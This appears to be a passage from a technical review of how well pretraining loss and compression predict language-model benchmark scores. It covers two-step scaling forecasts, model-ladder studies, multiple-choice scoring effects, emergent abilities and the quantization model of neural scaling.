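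A model's overall compression score is also an average, taken over different kinds of text, so which of two models compresses better can depend on the mix. Tan and colleagues found that models unusually good at compressing scientific papers for their overall level also tend to be unusually good at compressing code, and that news and fiction are linked in the same way. But performance on code and news, measured relative to overall level, is almost uncorrelated (−0.015). Gemma-4-31B compresses English fiction to 9.17 percent of its original size, against 9.73 percent for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, while the Qwen model compresses mathematics papers better, to 5.78 percent against 5.98.

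Benchmarks do a poor job of separating models that score near the top or bottom of the range. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, many of the models in the 2024 study score above 80 percent, which leaves little room to tell them apart, and the correlation is the weakest of the five knowledge benchmarks. On a four-option exam, a model that only guesses scores about 25 percent however badly it compresses. A forecaster who fits a line to either region will get a slope that is too shallow for the region in between.

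### Equal loss and unequal ability

Three coding models in the 2024 study compress Python almost equally well, at 0.262 to 0.268 bits per character, so they should have similar scores if compression determines ability. Code Llama 7B averages 32.7 points, StarCoder2-7B 38.7 and DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B 46.6. Huang and colleagues suspect that DeepSeek's coding models trained on private data resembling the benchmarks, but they could not confirm this.

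An earlier experiment removed differences in training data altogether. In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) used artificial languages with known probabilities, so they could calculate the lowest possible loss. Their models filled in masked words rather than predicting the next one. In one comparison, they trained two models of the same design and size, one normally and one with an extra objective meant to make it less useful for other tasks. The losses were almost identical, at 3.204 and 3.206, and the lowest possible loss was 3.196. The researchers then trained a simple classifier to do a task using each model's internal representation of a sentence. It reached 89.9 percent accuracy with the normal model and 83.1 percent with the other.

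Larger models also beat smaller ones at nearly the same loss, by 2.0 to 6.9 points. Many sets of weights predict equally well, and Liu and colleagues attribute these differences to which set training reaches. Training tends to reach "flat" sets, where small changes in the weights barely affect the loss, and the flatter models in their experiments did better on the tasks.

The experiment proves that loss can't fully determine ability, but it doesn't show that models with the same loss differ much in ability in practice. No developer would sabotage its own model like this, and the effect was clearest when the loss was almost as low as it could go. These differences could matter more if real models ever approach the lowest possible loss on ordinary text.

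### How training data sets the relation

For current models, a more practical cause of unequal ability is the training data. *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 6,000 checkpoints, which are copies of models saved during training. It plotted each model's loss on the correct answers to benchmark questions, rather than its scores, against its loss on general text. Changing the training data shifted the whole curve. Model size, context length and the settings of the training algorithm hardly moved it, and changing the tokenizer usually made only a minor difference. Replacing the Llama architecture with Mamba, which processes text very differently, also had little effect.

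Two of their 417-million-parameter Llama models show how large the shift can be. One was trained on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of web pages selected for educational value, and the other on C4, a broader web collection.

| Loss | Trained on FineWeb-Edu | Trained on C4 |
|---|---|---|
| Average over five general texts | 3.58 | 3.58 |
| Average over correct answers in five benchmarks | 4.04 | 4.78 |
| Correct answers in MMLU | 2.24 | 5.33 |
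| Correct answers in HellaSwag | 3.02 | 2.95 |
| Correct answers in PIQA (everyday physics) | 3.96 | 3.76 |

The models are equally good at predicting general text, but the one trained on educational pages is far better at predicting exam answers and slightly worse on the two common-sense tests.

When the training data stay the same, models with equal loss should have similar abilities even if almost everything else about them differs. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, call this the perplexity-capability correspondence and rely on it to draw conclusions about large models from small ones. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) also supports it. The paper compares several ways of expanding a training set at several model sizes, and all the runs fall on a single curve of average benchmark accuracy against bits per byte. A developer that keeps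 its data recipe fixed therefore has good grounds for forecasting average ability from loss. But developers often change the recipe between generations, and the curve from earlier models may then no longer apply.

Architecture may matter more than the comparison of Llama and Mamba suggests. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks, called experts, so the model can have many parameters without using them all for each token. *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks* (2025) found that adding experts kept lowering the pretraining loss, but beyond a certain size the models got worse at mathematical reasoning. *Parameters vs FLOPs* (2025) found a weaker effect. On many tasks, errors tracked loss closely whatever share of the experts was active, but on some tasks the models with fewer active parameters did worse at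 a similar loss, perhaps because they do less computation for each token. Lowering the loss by adding experts may therefore improve ability less than lowering it by the same amount in other ways, which matters because several of the largest open models use this design.

Some skills barely show up in the average. In the experiments of *Cracks in the Foundation* (2026), the ability to use long documents had almost no correlation with pretraining loss or with loss measured while the models were being adapted to long texts.

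In *SuperValid*, Sun, Tian and colleagues (2026) created separate test text for each of six areas of ability. They had a language model extract the concepts behind benchmark questions, find related passages on the web and rewrite them as new text. They then related each model's loss on this text to its average score with an S-shaped curve whose lower limit is the score from guessing. The curve fitted recent base models from several developers, including Qwen3, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, and the typical error across all their experiments was about 4 points. When the researchers changed the training data partway through a run, ordinary held-out loss abruptly stopped following its earlier relation to ability, while loss on the new text still followed its own closely.

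The method succeeds partly because its text derives from the same benchmarks whose scores it predicts. A Qwen model also did the rewriting, which may make the text easier for other Qwen models to predict. The method is promising for tracking a known ability as the training data change, but it is less useful for discovering an unexpected one, because researchers have to choose the ability before they can build the text.

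## Forecasting the score on one task from pretraining loss

Before a large training run, a developer may want to forecast the new model's score on a particular test, such as a set of programming problems. The model's loss isn't known yet either, so the developer has to forecast both. The usual method, the two-step forecast, uses small models to fit one curve that predicts loss from computing power and another that predicts score from loss. Some of these forecasts have been very accurate, but others have missed by 10 points or more on ordinary benchmarks.

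### Chaining two curves

The loss curve is a power law with a floor:

L(C) = E + A ÷ C^α

Here L is the loss and C is the computing power used in training, counted in arithmetic operations. E is the floor, A sets how far above it small models are, and α sets how quickly that gap shrinks as C grows. If α is 0.1, ten times the computing power removes about 21 percent of the gap.

The score curve is S-shaped:

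score(L) = g + (m − g) ÷ (1 + exp(k × (L − L₀)))

Here g is the score from guessing, m is the highest attainable score, L₀ is the loss at which the score is halfway between them, and k sets how steep the curve is at that point. The forecaster fits both curves to results from small models, then uses the loss curve to predict the big model's loss and the score curve to predict its score from that loss.

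Take an imaginary four-option exam with this score curve, where the loss is in bits per byte:

score = 0.25 + 0.75 ÷ (1 + exp(40 × (loss − 0.70)))

Suppose also that the loss is 0.50 + 0.40 ÷ C^0.1, with C in units of 10²⁰ operations.

| Operations in training | Loss in bits per byte | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 0.900 | 25.0% |
| 10²¹ | 0.818 | 25.7% |
| 10²² | 0.752 | 33.2% |
| 10²³ | 0.700 | 62.1% |
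| 10²⁴ | 0.659 | 87.7% |

Each tenfold increase in computing power lowers the loss by less than the one before, yet the score hardly moves at first and then nearly doubles in one step. (Whether a rise like this is a real jump in ability is a separate question.)

Where the curve is steep, a small error in the forecast loss produces a large error in the forecast score. A loss of 0.70 ± 0.02 gives a score anywhere from 48 to 77 percent. The curve is flatter at higher and lower losses, so the same error has less effect there. A loss of 0.80 ± 0.02 gives 26 to 28 percent, and a loss of 0.60 ± 0.02 gives 97 to 99 percent.

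The score curve can also be wrong. A forecaster whose largest model used 10²² operations has seen scores of only 25 to 33 percent. A gentler curve, with k at 30 and L₀ at 0.683, matches the first three scores in the table to within about 0.6 points, but it predicts 53 percent at 10²³ operations instead of 62, and 75 percent at 10²⁴ instead of 88. On an exam with 1,000 questions, chance moves a score near 26 percent by about 1.4 points, so the forecaster can't tell from the small models which curve is right.

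### The forecasts for GPT-4 and Llama 3

The best-known advance forecast of a task score is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI forecast GPT-4's coding score without using its loss, which it forecast separately. To forecast the loss, OpenAI fitted a power law with a floor to models that used at most 1/10,000 of GPT-4's computing power. Shortly after the training run began, it forecast the loss on code from its own codebase that was not in the training data, and it reports that the forecast was highly accurate.

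The coding forecast concerned HumanEval, a test in which a model writes short Python functions. Here OpenAI used models with at most 1/1,000 of GPT-4's computing power and registered its forecast before training ended. The formula links computing power directly to the pass rate, the share of a model's attempts that solve a problem:

−average of ln(pass rate) = a ÷ C^k

In this formula, a and k are positive constants that OpenAI fitted to the small models. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems because it could not estimate very low pass rates reliably, and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. It published the graph for the third-easiest group, where the forecast was very close. OpenAI says the forecasts for the other groups were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than forecast on the easiest problems. The report gives no numerical error for any group.

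This forecast was made in advance and extrapolated a long way, which makes it stronger evidence than a curve fitted afterwards. But it covers only problems that much weaker models could already solve occasionally. Forecasting an ability before any model has shown it is harder. The report also includes Hindsight Neglect, a task on which earlier models had done worse as they grew larger. GPT-4 reversed that trend, so extending it would have predicted a change in the wrong direction.

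Meta used a two-step forecast for its largest Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion parameters (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 2024). It first predicted the model's loss on the correct answers to ARC Challenge, a set of grade-school science questions, rather than on general text, and then used that loss to predict the score. Meta fitted the loss curve to training runs of up to 10²² operations, and the largest model used 3.8 × 10²⁵, or 3,800 times as many. According to Meta, the forecast only slightly underestimated the final score.

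The score curve required less extrapolation than the loss curve because Meta also fitted it to its older Llama 2 models, some of which had used far more computing power than the small runs. The Llama 2 models also had different training data and a different tokenizer, which could have distorted the curve but apparently didn't distort it much. Meta shows the result for one benchmark and doesn't quantify the error, so outsiders can't tell whether this forecast was typical or one of the better ones.

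### From one benchmark to many

Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, compared forecasts of an average with forecasts of single tasks. They trained 104 models, with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters, on three web datasets. Their second curve gives the error rate, the share of wrong answers:

error rate = ε − k × exp(−γ × L)

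The constants ε, k and γ come from the fit. The formula is shaped like the start of an S-curve, where scores begin to rise above guessing, but it does not level off near the top.

They then forecast the error rate of the 6.9-billion-parameter model from smaller models that had used a twentieth of its computing power. The table gives each miss as a percentage of the true error rate. If a model gets 40 percent of questions wrong, a miss of 25 percent means a forecast of 30 or 50 percent.

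| Training data | Average of 17 tasks | ARC-Easy (science) | LAMBADA (missing last words) | OpenBookQA (science) | HellaSwag (common sense) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 0.14% | 29% | 15% | 17% | 80% |
| RedPajama | 0.05% | 5% | 14% | 8% | 26% |
| RefinedWeb | 2.9% | 26% | 17% | 2% | 82% |

The forecasts of the average were excellent, but most single-task forecasts were poor. Even the best figure in the table was partly luck. When Gadre and colleagues removed one 1.4-billion-parameter model from the second fit, the error on the RedPajama average rose from 0.05 percent to 10.64 percent. They had also chosen the 17 tasks from a set of 46 because a model with 154 million parameters already beat guessing on them by at least 10 points. Loss was much easier to forecast than scores. They predicted it to within 0.7 percent using 1/300 of the target model's computing power.

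*Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (Bhagia, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports the most thorough test of single-task forecasts. A model ladder is a set of small models that share the design and data of a planned large one. This ladder had two target models from the open OLMo 2 family, one with 7 billion parameters trained on about 4 trillion tokens and one with 13 billion trained on about 5 trillion. It consisted of 16 models in four sizes, from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, with each size trained on four different amounts of text. The whole ladder took about 1 percent of the computing power of the two targets.

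Developers often train a model on much more text than would give the lowest loss for the money, because a smaller model is cheaper to run afterwards. Two models can therefore use the same computing power and end up with different losses. To allow for this, the ladder's loss curve has separate terms for the number of parameters, N, and the number of training tokens, D:

L(N, D) = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

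The loss here is in bits per byte of the correct answer. For HellaSwag, the fit gave a floor of 0.50. With the published constants, the 7-billion-parameter model is about 0.12 above this floor because of its limited size and another 0.03 because of its limited training text, which makes a loss of 0.65. The HellaSwag score curve, rearranged into the form used above, is

score = 0.26 + 0.73 ÷ (1 + exp(12.74 × (loss − 0.77)))

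This gives a forecast of about 86 percent, which was 1.2 points off the actual score. The curve is also gentler than the imaginary one, so an error of 0.01 bits per byte shifts the forecast by at most 2.3 points rather than 7.5.

| Task | Miss for the 7B model, in points | Miss for the 13B model, in points |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| PIQA | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| Social IQa (social situations) | 1.2 | 1.7 |
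| CommonsenseQA | 3.1 | 3.5 |
| OpenBookQA | 5.2 | 3.7 |
| ARC-Easy | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| ARC-Challenge | 10.4 | 11.1 |

These are good results for a ladder that used so little compute, and a developer could plan around an error of 1 or 2 points. The largest misses were on ARC-Challenge, the benchmark on which Meta had reported success. On both ARC tests, the ladder's loss curve predicted too high a loss, and the score forecasts were too low. Model size may explain part of the difference, since Meta's small runs included models with up to 16 billion parameters and the ladder's largest had 1.3 billion.

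Forecasts from the loss on general web text were more accurate on ARC-Challenge, with errors of 0.9 and 2.5 points, and had the smaller average error over the eight tasks. Bhagia and colleagues still recommend the loss on correct answers because its forecasts were more accurate on MMLU and HellaSwag, which have by far the most questions, and because general web text may not resemble a new task.

Noise in a task's loss gives some warning of a bad forecast. The researchers measured how much the loss varied across the last ten saved copies of their largest ladder model. On tasks where it varied more, the score curve tended to give worse forecasts for the large models (correlation 0.82 for the 7B model). Using a much smaller ladder also made forecasts worse. Cutting the ladder's computing power from 3.2 percent of the target's to 0.1 percent raised the relative error on MMLU from 1.3 percent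 to about 12 percent.

For all of these forecasts, the researchers hid the answer options from the models, as Huang and colleagues did with MMLU. In the usual format, which shows the options, the small models mostly guess. Bhagia and colleagues could forecast MMLU in that format only by fitting the score curve to early copies of the large models. Those forecasts missed by 0.3 and 0.4 points, but by then the 7B training run was about half finished and the 13B run about a quarter finished.

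### Tasks that follow no regular curve

Both curves assume that the score improves smoothly as the loss falls. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) checked this assumption on all 46 tasks that Gadre and colleagues had measured. Only 18 (39 percent) improved regularly, meaning that the scores lay close to a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. On the other tasks, scores got worse as the loss fell, rose and then dropped, stayed flat and then rose sharply, or showed a very noisy trend or none at all.

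The relation also changed with the text used to measure loss. On HellaSwag, models trained on C4 and models trained on RedPajama followed the same curve when loss was measured on C4 text, but the C4 models appeared much better at a given loss when it was measured on programming code. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, switching between the two texts reversed which training data looked better.

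Details of the test also affect the forecast. CommonsenseQA scores rose and fell irregularly in data from Gadre and colleagues, who used fewer answer options than usual, but improved smoothly in another group's experiments. That group saw no trend on BoolQ, a yes-or-no test, because its models' losses were too similar for one to appear.

The 39 percent figure doesn't measure how often two-step forecasts would succeed, because it counts a sudden S-shaped rise as irregular even though a two-step forecast allows for one. It also comes from models with at most 6.9 billion parameters, some of which were too weak for the harder tasks. Forecasts with larger models and well-chosen tasks should succeed more often. The result is still a good reason to plot a task's scores before trusting any curve. In their 2026 review, Lourie and colleagues add that better scoring rules remove some of the irregularity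 but not all of it.

### Multiple-choice scores and the wrong options

Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) explain in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* that multiple-choice scores are hard to forecast from the loss on the correct answer, because they also depend on the probabilities the model gives the wrong options. Suppose a model gives the correct answer to a four-option question a probability of 0.4. It answers correctly if it gives each of the other options 0.2, but wrongly if it gives one of them 0.6. Its loss on the correct answer is 1.32 bits in both cases.

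The researchers measured how much this reduces predictability, using five families of models and twelve benchmarks. For each question, they calculated how closely models' results followed the computing power used to train them. On ARC Challenge, the log-probability of the correct answer had a correlation above 0.75 with computing power for about 90 percent of the questions. When they rescaled the probabilities of the available options to add up to 1, that share fell to about 40 percent. Marking each answer as right or wrong weakened the correlation further.

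These effects don't cancel out over a whole exam. Moving probability from one wrong option to another changes the mark only when one of them is close to overtaking the correct answer, so the gains and losses don't necessarily balance. Better models also tend to give more probability to both the right and wrong options, presumably because they have learned what a plausible answer looks like. When the correct answers to two questions have the same probability, the probabilities of the wrong options can still differ by several orders of magnitude.

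Schaeffer and colleagues suggest forecasting the probability of every wrong option on every question, but leave open whether anyone can do this accurately. Bhagia and colleagues' ladder study provides a partial test, because they also tried a loss that takes the wrong options into account. This loss predicted scores slightly better on average when they used the large models' actual losses. But the complete forecasts were worse, missing by more than 5 points on average. On PIQA, which has two options, a loss of 0.69 nats corresponds to guessing and a loss of 0.65 to a score of 83 percent. The score changes by about 8 points for each 0.01 nats, as steeply as on the imaginary exam, so even a tiny error in the forecast loss causes a large error in the forecast score.

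### Fitting scores directly to computing power

If errors build up between the two curves, a forecaster might do better to leave out the loss and fit the score to computing power, as OpenAI did for HumanEval. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, compared the two approaches at Apple. They trained models with up to 17 billion parameters, used twelve benchmarks, and kept the training data and the ratio of tokens to parameters fixed. Their direct formula has only two constants, A and α, for each benchmark:

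−ln(score) = A ÷ C^α

Scores on multiple-choice tests are first rescaled so that guessing counts as 0 and a perfect result as 1. In the formula, each tenfold increase in computing power multiplies the negative logarithm of the score by the same factor. If one model scores 50 percent and another with ten times the computing power scores 60 percent, the negative logarithms are 0.693 and 0.511, so the factor is 0.737. Another tenfold increase would bring the negative logarithm to 0.376, which is a score of 69 percent.

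The researchers fitted each method to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ operations and forecast the results of runs up to 6.7 times as large. The direct formula missed by 1.5 points on average, and the two-step versions by 4.4 and 4.7. This comparison may leave out some of the harder benchmarks, since the direct formula's average miss is 2.0 points in a separate table covering all twelve. Its misses in that table range from 0.5 points on a science test to 5.6 on the math problems in GSM8K.

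Within the range of the data, an S-shaped curve based on loss accounted for more than 95 percent of the variation in scores. The two-step forecasts were still inaccurate beyond that range, and Krajewski and colleagues attribute this to small errors in the loss curve that the score curve then enlarged.

Bhagia and colleagues had found the opposite a year earlier. Their single-step forecasts, made from the numbers of parameters and tokens, were less reliable than their two-step forecasts and failed completely on CommonsenseQA. But they fitted a formula with seven constants to only 16 finished models. They also extrapolated much further, to models that used about 80 and 200 times as much computing power as the largest ladder model. The Apple result is good evidence for direct fits over short extrapolations with a fixed recipe, but offers little evidence about forecasts at a hundred times the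 computing power of the fitted models.

In *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) tested forecasts across larger gaps in compute. They used math problems that require a written solution, so there are no wrong options to complicate the score. Within Pythia, a family of open models, they used models trained with less compute to forecast the pass rate of the one trained with the most. They based forecasts separately on compute, on parameters and tokens, and on the probability a model gives to a reference solution. All three methods were about equally accurate. The forecast from compute became reliable only when the fit included models within a factor of about 100 of the target's compute.

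For the formula based on reference solutions, the fitted constants were already stable when the researchers used only models trained with about 100,000 times less compute than the target. This suggests that the link between the probability a model gives a good solution and its success at the task holds over a very wide range. Anyone making a forecast before training would still have to predict that probability for the new model, and any error would carry over into the forecast score. The study also covers only one family of fairly weak models and 128 problems from each of two benchmarks.

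The choice between the methods also depends on when the developer makes the forecast. Before training, a direct fit is simpler and avoids one source of error, so a two-step forecast is worth using only if it is more accurate. After pretraining, the developer can measure the model's loss, which leaves the score curve as the only source of error. The measured loss also reflects improvements in the training method, which a count of operations does not. Both methods are less reliable when the training data changes. When Krajewski and colleagues trained only on C4, their models did no better than chance on code and math, even though their other scores improved smoothly.

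### Replacing average loss with expert solutions

Some of the trouble may come from using average loss as the intermediate step. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) instead run a model over an expert's written solution to a problem and record measures of its predictions at each token, such as whether the expert's token was among the model's top five choices and how uncertain the model was. They then average these measures in ways that give more weight to informative tokens, such as rare ones. A model that can't yet solve a problem may still predict many of the steps in a good solution, so these averages can give a usable signal while the task score is still zero.

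The researchers used early checkpoints of a model to forecast its accuracy later in training, over an 18-fold increase in computing power. Forecasts based on their measures had roughly half the error of those based on loss or computing power. The researchers also ranked 18 reasoning models on six hard benchmarks, including competition math and programming. A combination of their measures, tested on benchmarks left out of the fit, had an average rank correlation of 0.81 with the scores, compared with 0.36 for loss on general web text.

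These models had gone through different kinds of post-training, so the 0.36 is not a fair test of compression as a measure of base models. Choosing more relevant text was not enough to fix the problem, since an earlier method that computes a weighted loss on expert reasoning reached only 0.33. The gain seems to come from combining several kinds of information about each prediction, which a single average loss leaves out. Patel and colleagues had to learn the best combination from models and benchmarks with known scores, so a forecaster facing an entirely new kind of task would have less evidence to work from.

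## Telling an abrupt gain from an effect of scoring

Most ways of forecasting a task score need weaker models that already do better than chance. On some tasks, however, the smaller models all score at chance, and then a larger one does far better. Wei, Tay and colleagues collected dozens of these cases in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). They called these abilities emergent and concluded that nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from the smaller models' results alone.

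One example is an arithmetic test of adding and subtracting three-digit numbers and multiplying two-digit ones. OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero across several orders of magnitude of training compute, then the score jumped with the 13-billion-parameter model, which took about 2 × 10²² operations to train. Google's LaMDA models made the same jump only at 10²³ operations and 68 billion parameters, so the size at which the ability appears differs between model families.

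Another case is Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 and Chinchilla models, trained with up to about 5 × 10²³ operations, did no better than chance. GPT-3's developers suspected that the architecture or the training objective was the cause, and suggested training a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters trained with 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations, later beat chance with the usual design, which reads text in one direction.

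A score can rise abruptly because the ability itself appears suddenly, or because the ability improves steadily and the scoring rule does not register the early progress. In the second case, a forecaster with a better scoring rule would have had some warning.

### How an all-or-nothing score creates a jump

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that scoring rules explain many of the reported cases. Many tests use an all-or-nothing score, which gives credit only when the whole answer is right. Suppose that a task takes 50 steps, that one mistake ruins it, and that the model is equally likely to get each step right:

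chance of finishing = (accuracy per step)^50

| Accuracy per step | Surprisal per step in bits | Chance of finishing 10 steps | Chance of finishing 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.322 | 11% | 0.001% |
| 90% | 0.152 | 35% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 0.074 | 60% | 8% |
| 99% | 0.014 | 90% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 0.001 | 99% | 95% |

Raising accuracy per step from 90 to 99 percent takes a model from almost never completing the 50-step task to completing it more than half the time. The surprisal column connects this to compression. At 90 percent accuracy, 50 steps have a total surprisal of 7.6 bits, which gives a completion rate of 2^−7.6, or 0.5 percent. A steady fall in surprisal therefore produces a sharp rise in completed tasks, and the rise is sharper for longer tasks.

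A small test makes the rise look even more abrupt. A model that succeeds 0.5 percent of the time has about a 60 percent chance of getting every question wrong on a 100-question test, and a reader would then conclude that it lacks the ability. On 10,000 questions, it would get about 50 right.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether scoring can make a gradual gain look abrupt, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition on GPT-3 models with 350 million to 175 billion parameters. When only exactly correct answers counted, accuracy on answers of four or five digits rose sharply with model size. They then rescored the same answers by token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or replace to correct an answer, and the improvement became smooth. With a larger test set, every model beat chance even when only exactly correct answers counted.

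They also looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of at least 220 tasks. Over 92 percent of the emergent abilities that Wei had identified there appeared under two scores, exact match and a multiple-choice mark that counts only the model's top answer. This percentage would be more informative if the paper compared it with how often BIG-Bench tasks use those two scores, since both are common. The paper's stronger point is that a few apparent jumps will occur by luck, because the tasks, with about 40 scores each and about 10 families of models, make some 88,000 combinations.

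In another experiment, the researchers created a jump on purpose. They trained small networks to compress and rebuild photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted only the photographs rebuilt to within a chosen margin of error, the ability to rebuild photographs seemed to appear suddenly.

This is convincing evidence that a scoring rule can produce a jump, and that it did so in GPT-3's arithmetic. It doesn't show that every jump has this cause, as the researchers acknowledge. Wei and colleagues had already found that, on six BIG-Bench tasks, the loss on the right answer improved as small models grew, even while their scores stayed flat. They considered this only a partial explanation because it didn't let them predict the model size at which scores would rise.

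### When only the finished task counts

People sometimes care about the all-or-nothing score rather than the smooth one. A program that fails at the last of 50 steps is of little use to someone who needs it to work, and an attacker who must complete every stage of an intrusion gains little from completing most of them. For both, a rise in the rate of complete success from 0.5 to 61 percent is a real change in what the model can do for them, even if nothing inside the model changed abruptly.

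A smooth score is useful for forecasting only if it is chosen before the jump, which is much harder than finding a score that smooths out a known jump. The computer scientist Tianshi Li objected that the 2023 paper doesn't explain which scores will jump, or when (Quanta Magazine, 2024). Wei, in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, also argued that emergence isn't easy to predict from the results of smaller models.

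For a task with known steps, though, the forecaster has an obvious candidate, which is accuracy per step. From it one can calculate the longest task that a model finishes half the time:

number of steps = ln 0.5 ÷ ln(accuracy per step)

This gives about 7 steps at 90 percent accuracy, 14 at 95, 69 at 99 and 693 at 99.9. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses this relation to argue that seemingly slow progress on short questions can mean fast growth in the length of tasks a model can complete.

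The calculation assumes that every step carries the same risk, which isn't true of real models. The same paper found that accuracy changes over the course of a long task and that models sometimes correct their own mistakes. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) proposed that an agent has a constant risk of failing for each minute the task would take a human. Ord withdrew the idea in 2026, after later analyses suggested that the risk declines as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) points out that a mixture of easy and hard tasks could produce the same data, and that researchers can distinguish the two explanations only by running agents repeatedly on the same task.

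A forecast based on a model's average accuracy per step can be too low when some tasks are harder than others. Suppose a model is 99 percent accurate per step on half of a set of 50-step tasks and 90 percent accurate on the other half. Its average accuracy is 94.5 percent, and raising that to the 50th power predicts that it will finish 6 percent of the tasks. It will actually finish 31 percent, nearly all of them from the easier half.

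### Abilities that stay at chance until a certain loss

The best evidence that some sudden gains are more than a scoring effect comes from Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained more than 30 models with the same mixture of English and Chinese text, tokenizer and design. For the main comparison, they saved checkpoints while training models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and tested the checkpoints on 12 benchmarks.

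On each benchmark, all three model sizes followed the same curve when scores were plotted against pretraining loss. On eight benchmarks, including the common-sense test HellaSwag, scores rose from the start as the loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, a Chinese exam called C-Eval, the math problems in GSM8K and a Chinese translation of those problems), scores stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2. The improvement then started suddenly but continued gradually.

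Du and colleagues then tried continuous scores, which give partial credit, on MMLU and C-Eval. The probability of the correct answer showed the same flat stretch and turn. The Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in a model's probabilities for all the options, improved before the turn, but the researchers explain that this is misleading because the score can improve without the model getting better at picking the right answer. A model that gives each of four options a probability of 0.25 has a Brier score of 0.75. A model that gives 0.7 to an option chosen at random and 0.1 to each of the others averages 1.02, and it can improve to 0.75 by spreading its probabilities evenly.

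This weakens one of the arguments against emergence. Schaeffer and colleagues found that jumps in the performance of LaMDA models disappeared when they replaced the multiple-choice grade with the Brier score. Some of that smooth improvement could have come from the models becoming less overconfident. Ruling this out would require checking whether the small models' Brier scores were better than the score from giving every answer equal probability.

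The evidence for a real threshold at 2.2 is also incomplete. Du and colleagues didn't rescore GSM8K, whose problems take several steps but are marked only on the final answer, so its flat stretch could still come from all-or-nothing marking. On MMLU, the turn may partly reflect models learning to answer in the multiple-choice format, which the small models in Bhagia and colleagues' ladder couldn't handle. However, Du and colleagues note that scores on RACE, a reading test with a similar format, improved from the start. They suspect that the two tests differ because of the difficulty of their questions.

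Loss predicts when an ability will start to improve better than model size does. A small model trained for a long time and a large one trained briefly start to improve at the same loss, so a developer that knows this threshold can work out which planned models will cross it. Suppose that a developer's loss follows 1.5 + 1.2 ÷ C^0.1, with C in units of 10²⁰ operations. If an ability starts to improve at a loss of 2.2, the developer needs about 2.2 × 10²² operations to reach it. A small error in the threshold changes this estimate considerably. If the true threshold is 2.15, the requirement more than doubles to 4.6 × 10²² operations.

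Du and colleagues found the threshold of 2.2 only after they had models on both sides of it. The results above 2.2 gave no sign of where the threshold would be, and the results below it don't show where the next ability will start, or whether there will be one. The value also depends on their tokenizer and mixture of text, so another developer can't use it.

### Smooth averages made of sudden gains

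Loss curves can stay smooth even if abilities start suddenly, because the loss is an average over all tokens and a new ability may affect very few of them. Suppose that one token in 10,000 depends on a certain skill, and that mastering it raises the probability of the right token from 5 to 80 percent, which lowers the loss on each of those tokens by 4 bits. The average loss then falls by 4 ÷ 10,000, or 0.0004 bits per token. At four bytes per token, this is 0.0001 bits per byte. Even a test on 10,000 documents can have a margin of error 30 times as large, so the drop would not be noticeable on the loss curve.

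Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed that the whole loss curve consists of such steps. In their theory, a model's knowledge comes in separate skills, called quanta, that it either has or lacks. Bigger models and longer training add more of them, starting with those that help on the most tokens. The theory assumes that the share of tokens that need the k-th skill is proportional to 1 ÷ k^(1+α). After n skills, the loss is then approximately

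loss = floor + constant ÷ n^α

The average loss follows the familiar smooth power law, even though the model learns each skill all at once. When α is 0.4, about 630 times as many tokens depend on the first skill as on the hundredth, so each later skill lowers the average loss by less. A model can't do a task that requires several skills together until it has learned the rarest of them, which lowers the loss least.

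The researchers tested the theory on an artificial problem made of 500 puzzles, some much more common than others. The loss on each puzzle stayed flat and then dropped, at different times for different puzzles, and the average loss across all of them followed a power law.

Real text fits the theory less well. Michaud and colleagues found that in the Pythia models, loss on some tokens dropped at a single model size, but loss on most tokens fell at several sizes. They suggest that predicting the second group depends on several skills. This is plausible but hard to refute, because enough small steps can reproduce any gradual curve.

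*What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) also objects that researchers can identify quanta only after the fact, that the results often don't match any skill a person would recognize, and that the theory treats skills as independent when some build on others. According to *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), the theory usually underestimates how fast loss falls as training continues. The paper reports that its "domino" model, in which a network learns skills one after another, agrees better with published results on this point, though that model also fails to match some observations. A forecaster can learn from this work that loss can fall smoothly even when skills appear suddenly, but not yet which skills future models will learn or at what losses they will learn them.

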